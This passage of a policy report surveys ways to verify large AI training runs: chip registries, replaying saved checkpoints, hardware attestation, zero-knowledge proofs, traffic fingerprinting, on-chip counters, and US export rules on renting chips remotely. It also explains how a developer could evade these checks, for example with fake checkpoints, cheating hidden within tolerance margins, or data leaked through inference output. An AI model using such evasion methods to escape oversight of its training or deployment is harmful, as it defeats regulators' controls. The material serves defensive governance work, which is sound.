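The method depends on accurate identifiers. If a customer uses a subsidiary at one provider and the parent company at another, the identifiers will not match unless both providers have traced the owner. A dishonest provider could also add companies that aren't its customers to its list to find out whether they rent from a rival, so an auditor would have to check the lists. Even when both providers are honest, a match reveals to each that its customer also buys from the other, which may be sensitive for a company that has not announced its suppliers.

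US antitrust law is a further obstacle because it restricts what competing providers may tell each other. Egan and Heim recommend that the Department of Commerce work with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance, and suggest that Congress could protect the exchange by law. They take some hope from a 2014 statement in which the two antitrust agencies said that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. That precedent only partly fits, because a large customer's chip-hours are close to a sales record, whereas data about a cyber attack reveals little about sales. The risk is smaller if the figures go only to a regulator and the providers learn only that an inquiry has begun.

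### Training across many sites

Sharing between a few large providers would not cover a run on hardware that none of them owns. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which many contributors supply computing power and no central body is in charge. With decentralized training, a regulator may have nobody to ask for a report. Both kinds of long-distance training have become easier because new algorithms let chips exchange results less often.

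Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing thresholds by training on scattered hardware, though at a much higher cost than in one data center. He extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and the largest published run with these methods used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of 10^26. Costs rise steeply with scale, and he considers such runs commercially unattractive under current rules. Kryś and colleagues add that the new algorithms for training on scattered hardware change how developers use chips but do not reduce how many they need. A regulator can therefore still count chips when it cannot find a large data center.

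Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well he expects them to work. The ratings are his own judgments, not results of the simulation.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
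| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. A registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire AI chips. It suits this problem because scattered training is less efficient and so needs more chips, which makes it harder to rely on the few missing from the registry. Future chips could also confirm roughly where they are by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Chips already in use cannot do this without suitable firmware, and replacing them with newer ones will take years.

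A proposed international agreement would ban large training runs and require registration of any group of chips faster than 16 H100s. Rahman argues that it should also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s, because a cluster's memory determines how large a model it can hold. In his simulation, with this added rule, a hidden project needs about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly half as much again.

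Rahman expects the memory limit to affect few ordinary users, since a standard server with eight older chips has 640 gigabytes, but newer chips make that less certain. By his figures, each chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems has 192 gigabytes and more than twice the speed of an H100, so eight of them would exceed both limits. Limits this low might suit a treaty that bans large runs, but an ordinary reporting law that used them would make many universities and small companies register even though they could never approach 10^26 FLOP. A domestic regulator could use the same idea with much higher limits.

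The remaining measures work better when there are more sites. A hidden network needs people to buy, install and repair equipment in many places, and any of them could report it. Rahman's model for encouraging reports is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Inspectors who find one site may also find evidence that leads to the others. He recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer methods allow training to continue when some sites drop out. Investigators could also trace the payments, since buying hardware on this scale leaves records even when the buyer spreads it out.

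For rented chips, much of this registry already exists, because cloud providers have inventories of their machines and know who is using them. The main gap is in chips owned by small providers, private companies and resellers. To close it, a regulator would need to get sales records from chip makers and their distributors, and require later owners to report changes of ownership.

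## Proving facts about a run without showing it

Billing records and chip registries show how much computation a company could have done. A customer may want to prove something more exact, for example that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP or used the declared code, without handing over the code, data or weights.

Proving a fact about one run is easier than proving that there were no other runs. A developer could truthfully show that its declared run took 8 × 10^25 FLOP while training a second model on other machines. To prove that it stayed within a limit, it also has to account for the rest of its chips.

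### Saving a run so that others can repeat parts of it

Repeating a stretch of training from the same weights, with the same settings and the same data in the same order, produces nearly the same new weights. Developers already save the weights regularly during a run, as checkpoints, so a verifier can take one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed it and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

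Researchers first proposed proofs about training runs as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to government rules on large runs. The developer keeps a transcript of the run (the data, settings and checkpoints) and gives the verifier only hashes of it. The two sides check parts of the run on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both trust, with no outside connection.

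Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a model with a trillion parameters. With invented figures, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before the run, the developer gives the regulator a hash of its settings and of its data in the order of use. A public random-number generator produces the starting weights from a short seed.
2. During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint after every 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, or about 2,000 terabytes for all of them. The developer keeps these and sends the regulator only their hashes, which come to 32 kilobytes.
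3. After the run, the regulator picks some segments at random.
4. The developer loads the data and the two checkpoints for each of these segments onto the trusted cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the results.
5. The cluster works out the total computation from the transcript. It tells the regulator only which segments passed and whether the total is below 10^26 FLOP.

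If a share q of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − q)^k

The exact numbers, if the regulator never picks the same segment twice, are:

| False segments out of 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |

Even 29 checks take 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than two months on 1,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

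Random checks miss small lies, but a lie about a compute threshold has to be large. Suppose the developer really used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it spread the extra work over the whole run, any segment the regulator picked would fail the check. If it put the extra work into ten segments, each would contain about fifty times the declared computation, and the weights would probably change by a suspicious amount.

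A developer could cheat by training in secret first and declaring the half-finished weights as the starting point. To prevent this, the starting weights must come from a public random number generator. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the generator's seed from a hash of the training data and use the same seed to set the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single item in the declared dataset, the whole order changes and no longer matches the checkpoints.

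They also found a cheaper test that can show the verifier which segments to repeat. A model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage gradually fades. They measure it as

memorization = average error on texts held back from training − error on this text

In a run of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, memorization of a text peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it. Fake checkpoints that the researchers made by blending real ones did not show this pattern. Testing 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent of the original run's computation, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats.

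The memorization test cannot reveal data that the developer added secretly, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist before the run starts. Choi and colleagues let the verifier see the data, code and weights, and leave secrecy to future work.

Different chips give slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to allow some difference, and a cheat can hide within that margin. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tried to narrow the margin by comparing gradients, the adjustments that training calculates at each step, rather than the weights. They measured how much honest runs varied across GPUs and set the margin accordingly. None of the attacks they tested got past this check, while each of three older methods, including the one by Choi and colleagues, failed in at least one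 setting. Checking random parts of the run added 14.3 percent to the computation.

Su and colleagues designed their scheme for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune an open model and want to check the provider's work. The checkers know the original model and the data, and the scheme does not keep data private in a dispute. Honest work failed the comparison less than 0.5 percent of the time when the settings stayed fixed. If the same rate applied to each segment of a large run, 29 checks could produce a false alarm about one time in seven. A regulator should therefore treat a failed segment as a reason to look further.

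### Looking for runs that nobody declared

Shavit proposes that chips take snapshots too, because a developer's own checkpoints will not reveal a run it has kept secret. The firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage and save a hash for inspectors. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner for a transcript that explains each one.

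The number of inspections needed depends on how many chips a secret run would use. Doing 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, the run would use roughly one in 25, and Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching it. For ten million chips, it would take about 6,000. He assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Only snapshots taken after a run passes the limit are evidence of a violation, so these figures apply to runs that reach twice the limit.

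This firmware does not exist yet. Many chips already sold lack the security features it would need, and it could not by itself distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first. He also leaves open how to prove that a transcript is genuine, since a developer with enough time and computing power might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights.

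### Attestation by the hardware

The two sides could do without a trusted cluster if the machines that carry out the training produced reliable evidence themselves. In confidential computing, a program runs in a protected part of the machine that the operating system, and even the machine's owner, cannot look into. Attestation shows an outsider what is running there:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with a matching public key.
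2. When the machine starts, it accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and takes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the machine signs it together with the hash. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with one that the customer filed earlier.

Nvidia's H100 already has built-in keys, signed firmware and attestation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms. The GPU needs a similarly protected processor beside it to check its attestation report.

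If the hashes match, the verifier knows that the declared code is running, but not what the code does or how much computation it has used. Proving that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP would also require the protected environment to contain a small counting program that the verifier has read and approved. The customer's own code could remain secret.

The verifier must trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Attackers have repeatedly breached Intel's SGX, an earlier technology of this kind for ordinary processors. They can also learn secrets from a protected program's power use and timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. A cloud customer has less opportunity to cheat because it never has physical access to the chip. This protection disappears if the provider helps the customer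 or the developer owns the data center.

Attestation is also hard to extend to a whole cluster. Ansari says that confidential computing does not yet work across several GPUs, citing an earlier design study. That study expected Nvidia to add support in its next generation of chips, so newer products may have removed this limit. A regulator would still need evidence covering every chip in a run, and Ansari concludes that attestation needs more research before governments can rely on it for AI accelerators.

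### What a provider can still see

Confidential computing protects customers from their cloud provider, the company a reporting law would require to monitor them. As more customers use it, providers can learn less from the chips' own readings.

In a protected environment, as on a bare metal machine, the customer may control the software that reads the chip. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could then not rely on the readings. A manufacturer may also disable detailed performance counters in a protected environment, because the counters could leak the secrets the environment is meant to protect. Which readings remain depends on the product and its settings.

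| Signal | Under confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, hours and network layout | Remains, since the provider assigns the machines |
| Power into a server or rack, and heat out of it | Remains, if the provider measures it outside the protected environment |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Remains on the provider's own network, even when the traffic is encrypted |
| Readings from the chip, such as memory use and utilization | May disappear, or reach the provider only through the customer's software |
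| Code, data and weights | Hidden, as intended |

The provider can still calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation, and can still use an external power meter to look for the regular pattern of power use that training produces. It mainly loses the detail that helps distinguish training from similar work. A law or contract could restore some of that detail by requiring the chip to sign a few agreed readings and send them to the provider, though the customer would lose a little of the secrecy it paid for.

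### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a training run, the developer first commits to its data and weights by sending a value that fixes them but does not reveal them. It then expresses the calculations of the run as equations between polynomials. The verifier only needs to test these at random points, because two different polynomials agree at very few points. For polynomials in one variable, a false equation passes a test with a probability of at most

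d / |F|

where d is the degree of the polynomials and |F| is the size of the set from which the verifier picks the point. In practice, this set can have more than 10^76 members.

The verifier therefore has to trust only the mathematics and the software, and needs no trusted cluster or secure chip. A proof of every training step would also show how many steps the declared model took, but it could not rule out that the developer had trained other models.

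The obstacle is the computation needed to make the proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is harder to prove than inference because it is long, often involves randomness and carries its state from one step to the next. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest network for which anyone has proved full training steps has 10.1 million parameters. Kaizen, the system used for that network, takes 882 seconds to prove one step, though checking the proof takes only 0.13 seconds. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network of about the same size, so proving time depends heavily on the design of the network and the proof. A model with a trillion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than either network.

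Researchers have gone further with fine-tuning that trains only a small added part, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this kind of training on models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step took about 17 seconds with a small adapter and 31 seconds with one twice the size. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days. This method could suit a company that wants to show a client how it adapted a model, but such fine-tuning uses far too little computation to matter for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

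Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model performs, rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses some test texts, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. The developer then proves how well the model predicts those texts. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on adding up measurements of separate operations. A regulator could use such a proof to check what a model can do, but not how much computation went into it.

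Proofs of inference indicate how far current methods are from proving a frontier training run. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that an earlier system took about 72 times the normal prompt-processing time to prove the output of a 400-billion-parameter model. If proving training took only 72 times as much computation as the training itself, proving a month-long run on 100,000 chips would require 7.2 million chips for another month. The actual amount of computation would probably be much higher.

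### Traffic fingerprints and unexplained chip-hours

A data center's operator can also try to prove that it had too little spare computing capacity for a secret run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how the operator would record what each chip did, let the verifier check parts of the record, and then argue that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for such a run. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed can do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. To rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, the operator has to explain at least 68 percent of the chip-hours. If the verifier assumes that a secret run could reach peak speed, this rises to 87 percent.

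In many data centers, much of the declared work will be inference. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that could provide evidence of this work by hashing all traffic in and out of the building. A secure facility could later check samples of the traffic by repeating some of the declared queries and seeing whether they produce the recorded answers. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the gateway uses, so neither can hide a message in them.

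The operator could still hide messages in the answers. Repeating a query on slightly different hardware or settings can change some of the words, and the verifier has to tolerate this. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second. At that rate, the operator could send out a secretly trained 2-terabyte model in less than five days.

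Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would close most of this gap, and DeepSeek has released some that reportedly runs only slightly slower. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The secure facility and the physical search for other connections would cost extra.

### A counter on the chip

A tamper-resistant counter on every chip would be the most direct proof of how much computation took place. It could count all the work, declared or not, without revealing what the work was. Ansari compares three ways to build one.

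The cheapest method uses counters that chips already have. According to Ansari, the H100 can count operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. But manufacturers made these counters to find faults, and someone who controls the firmware may be able to change them. The counters might be good enough for a cloud provider that cooperates with its own government.

Another design spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each has an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works, and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but no common enclosure protects them. Whoever issues the allowances could also switch off the chip, which goes well beyond measuring its work.

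The third design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. All data to and from the chip passes through this processor, which counts the operations and signs the totals. If someone opens the case, the processor erases its secret keys. FlexHEG could combine the totals of many chips without counting the same work twice, and could keep hashes of the training data. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

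Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter estimate for one version of FlexHEG, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips. That would avoid the wait for new chips, but somebody would still have to install and inspect the devices in every data center.

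### What exists and what is only a design

The two feasibility reviews, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* from November 2024 and Ansari's from April 2026, largely agree that physical inspections and the records cloud providers already keep are usable now, while most of the technical proofs need years of work. Both reviews rely mainly on published proposals, so their ratings are informed judgments rather than test results. Neither covers the work from June 2026 onward.

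| Method | What the verifier must trust | What people have built or tested | What a large run would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of a saved run | A shared cluster, and checks without a mathematical guarantee | Experiments on small models and on fine-tuning | A large trusted cluster, and a method for reinforcement learning |
| Attestation | The manufacturer and the chip's security | Commercial products | Evidence from every chip, an approved counting program and better protection against physical attack |
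| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software | Full training steps for networks of about 10 million parameters | An enormous reduction in cost |
| Traffic fingerprints | Its own equipment, and a search for hidden connections | A design and a partial software simulation | A working device, and inference that repeats exactly |
| A counter on the chip | The manufacturer and the protection against tampering | Ordinary performance counters | New chips or added devices |

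How secure a method has to be depends on who might cheat. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. A company that rents its chips and faces a heavy fine is much easier to guard against than a government with its own laboratories. In both cases, inspectors with physical access to the site can compensate for some of the technology's current limits.

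Saving and hashing a transcript needs no new hardware, and Shavit suggests that companies could start doing this voluntarily for their large runs. A regulator that received the hashes during a run could check parts of the run once a trusted cluster was available, provided the developer had kept the checkpoints and data. If nobody records the hashes during the run, the regulator will have no independent way to tell whether a transcript submitted years later is the original.

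## What laws have asked of cloud providers

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, no technical proof of the kind described above was ready for a large training run, and the order relied on written reports instead. Cloud providers had to report any very large clusters they owned, and they would also have to report some of their foreign customers' training runs.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposals

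For clusters, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to tell the Commerce Department its location and computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, this applied to machines in one data center connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed in 16-bit calculations. The owner did not have to name its customers or say what ran on the cluster. Developers separately had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

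The duty concerning foreign customers needed a regulation, which Commerce proposed in January 2024. The proposed rule covered US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computers on which customers run their own software. Providers would have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. They would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about the training.

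Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the report was to include the customer's contact and payment details, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the security practices. A provider knows the type of chip from its own records, but it would usually have to ask the customer when the run would end. The proposal did not require anyone to read code or search for hidden runs. Commerce left the exact technical conditions that would make a model reportable to a later rule.

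Under a second part of the proposal, US providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and certify each year that they had a program for doing so. This part had little to do with AI. It came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers.

Cloud companies and trade associations objected in their comments that a provider often cannot tell what a customer does with rented machines. They also warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the identity checks, and that the checks could conflict with foreign privacy law. The first objection is strongest on the question of how useful a model would be to hackers, because, as Lu points out, a provider cannot see that.

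In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed a permanent version of the duties on developers and cluster owners. Every quarter, US companies would have had to report any plans for the next six months to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster of more than 10^20 operations per second. BIS would then have asked them about their training plans, security and safety test results, and about who held the model weights. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. A cloud provider would have had to report a large enough cluster, but the customer training a model on it would have reported the run.

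### California's clause on clusters

California's SB 1047 came closest to a know-your-customer law for large training runs. The bill mostly concerned developers, but one clause applied to anyone operating a cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it gave
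- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the IP addresses and times of access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training and any models running on the cluster

Unlike the federal proposal, the clause covered American customers as well as foreign ones. The operator would have shared its records only on request, so the state would not automatically have learned of a large run. The operator would also have filled three of the roles that Heim and colleagues distinguish, as a record keeper, a verifier of the customer's intentions and, through the shutdown, an enforcer.

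Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. California's next law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, does not include the bill's requirements for cloud providers.

### What the change of president left

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 and three days later ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. Commerce had not finalized either of its 2024 proposals by then. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign customers' training runs but left Trump's 2021 order in place, so Commerce still had a basis for requiring identity checks.

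The Biden administration had also tried to control who could build large data centers abroad. In autumn 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a program for approving foreign data centers to receive advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further by requiring a license for advanced chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo had none. The countries in between, such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a national cap on computing power, which approved operators could exceed.

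Large cloud providers that received approval had to report on their own hardware. According to a copy of the conditions on CustomsMobile, an operator with the broadest kind of approval had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. If it was based in an allied country, it could also place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside a list of allied countries. BIS would have learned from these notices where the chips were going, but not what customers trained on them.

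Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. At the same time, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", a sign of possible prohibited use that an exporter must look into. This left a gap in the controls. Since October 2023, sellers had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but the company could apparently rent the same chips in a data center outside China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

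### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS moved to close this gap in November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It amends only the export regulations, so it does not revive either of the 2024 reporting proposals.

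The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender knows they are going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP is the measure of peak computing capacity used in export controls. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. These embargoes cover China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other countries. A subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

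This licensing rule applies to companies from named countries and does not require cloud providers to report large training runs in general. Suppose a data center in Germany rents 800 H100s, about 12.7 million TPP, to a Chinese company for one week. The chips could do about 2 × 10^23 useful FLOP, roughly 0.2% of 10^26, but the rental would still exceed the capacity limit. If a French company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in the same building for its own purposes, nobody would have to tell BIS about the run.

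Section 744.24 also does not cover data centers inside the United States, according to National Law Review, because chips installed there have not been exported. The new rule therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The abandoned proposal of January 2024, which covered largely different cases, could have required that company's American provider to report a large training run.

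The same article estimates that a customer would exceed the limit with only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or four racks of the later GB300 system. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed a customer more than twice as much computing power each year without a license.

A restricted company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its rented chips between two sites if they are "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers separate sites connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". However, if the customer uses two unconnected providers, the text does not clearly add their capacity together.

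The rule also does not clearly settle whether an operator must add up the TPP of several restricted customers at one site, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each would have about 7.9 million TPP apiece, below the limit, but 15.8 million together.

### Knowing the customer's customer

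The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and under the export regulations "knowledge" includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. A chip seller might therefore prefer not to ask who its buyer's tenants are. Under the rule, however, the seller should obtain information on how the data center checks its customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by restricted persons. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale.

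The checks must also cover companies other than the one that signs the rental contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the limit applies to computing power for an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. A German start-up that rents 800 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai could therefore trigger the license requirement, even if no Chinese company logs in to the machines.

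A data center operator can use account records to check ownership, but not to find out whom a model is for. The rule does not require the operator to read code or data, so in practice the operator will have to rely on what customers declare. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators get statements from customers about how they will use the chips, including for training, and reserve the right to audit them. Workload classification would not help much here, because it could show that the start-up was training a model but not that the client was in Shanghai.

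Under the one notable exception, a restricted company may use more than 12 million TPP without a license if it uses the chips exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The definition excludes any system that generates new text, images or code. The supplier must file a report with BIS that gives the customer's name, the amount of computing power supplied and the checks carried out. Confirming exclusive use is similarly difficult, because somebody would have to know what runs on the chips at all times, and the supplier will probably have to rely on what the customer says.

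### What BIS learns, and when

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to prohibited users. BIS will receive much of its information through the license applications, which it reviews case by case. It will also receive monthly reports, because recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement only if the exporter reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

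According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, and the destination, product, quantity, TPP and date. If an American cloud provider installs 10,000 B200s at its own site in Malaysia, BIS will learn from this report that 360 million TPP of capacity has arrived there, but not who rents the chips or whether anyone trains a model on them. For these five countries, the reports and license applications could serve as a partial registry of chips, the measure that Rahman rates highly against hidden training networks.

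The duty to get a license continues after delivery. If a data center buys chips for permitted customers and later gives a restricted company more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that foreign data centers run by American companies are not exempt. An operator must therefore track how much capacity each customer group uses, which is a simple form of compute accounting.

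Data centers that already served restricted companies on this scale before the rule came out have 90 days to get a license to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough, because the operator must already have the license. The provision doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing power it applies to, though BIS seems to mean the same 12 million TPP. Katten also found a contradiction about recommender systems. The rule exempts them, but BIS's introduction says that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

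### The dispute over legal authority

Export control law covers goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. A customer who rents a chip receives none of these, only the results of its own computation. BIS used to say, in advice quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

BIS now regulates chip rentals through its controls on the chips themselves. It treats a change of use as a transfer of the hardware, which lets it present the rule as a control on goods. This argument is most convincing for a new shipment, when the exporter knows in advance that the chips will serve a restricted company. It is weaker when a data center has owned its chips for two years and is only accepting a new customer.

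BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had apparently believed it needed the act to regulate remote access, and says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. If the bill does not pass Congress before the current term ends in early January 2027, it must start again in the next Congress.

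WilmerHale also reads the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a sign of disagreement within the government. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The October 2023 control requires a license for chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. In its most contentious claim, BIS now says that this control has always covered a data center in a third country if such an entity bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the computing power. BIS encourages companies that read the control more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments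 "contestable".

Some evidence contradicts the reading by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The published text of the older control gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located outside China, which would possess the chips and not just rent time on them. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reports that when BIS issued that control in 2023, it also asked the public how to deal with cloud services used to train AI, which suggests that it had not settled the question. BIS could answer that a customer using most of a data center is a special case, because the operator has in effect bought the chips for that customer.

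### Monitoring required by a supplier

A chip maker can require monitoring without a new law. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that data center operators could choose to use to monitor fleets of GPUs. It has since required partners to use the product, called Fleet Intelligence. The software collects readings such as power draw, utilization, memory traffic and errors, and helps operators find faulty or badly cooled machines.

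These readings overlap with the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, so software of this kind could supply much of the data for workload classification. But Nvidia's requirement is a contract term with no compute threshold, and it does not oblige anyone to tell a government about a training run. It also gives data to Nvidia, which customers may not trust. For example, a developer that designs its own chips competes with Nvidia and may not want Nvidia to see how busy its rented GPUs are.

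### Laws that put the duty on developers

The EU's AI Act regulates large training runs through the developer, which it calls the "provider" of a model. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. It must record the computation, training time and energy used in its technical documentation. A cloud provider has these duties only for models it develops itself, so the Commission receives the developer's figure without a matching statement from the company that owned the chips.

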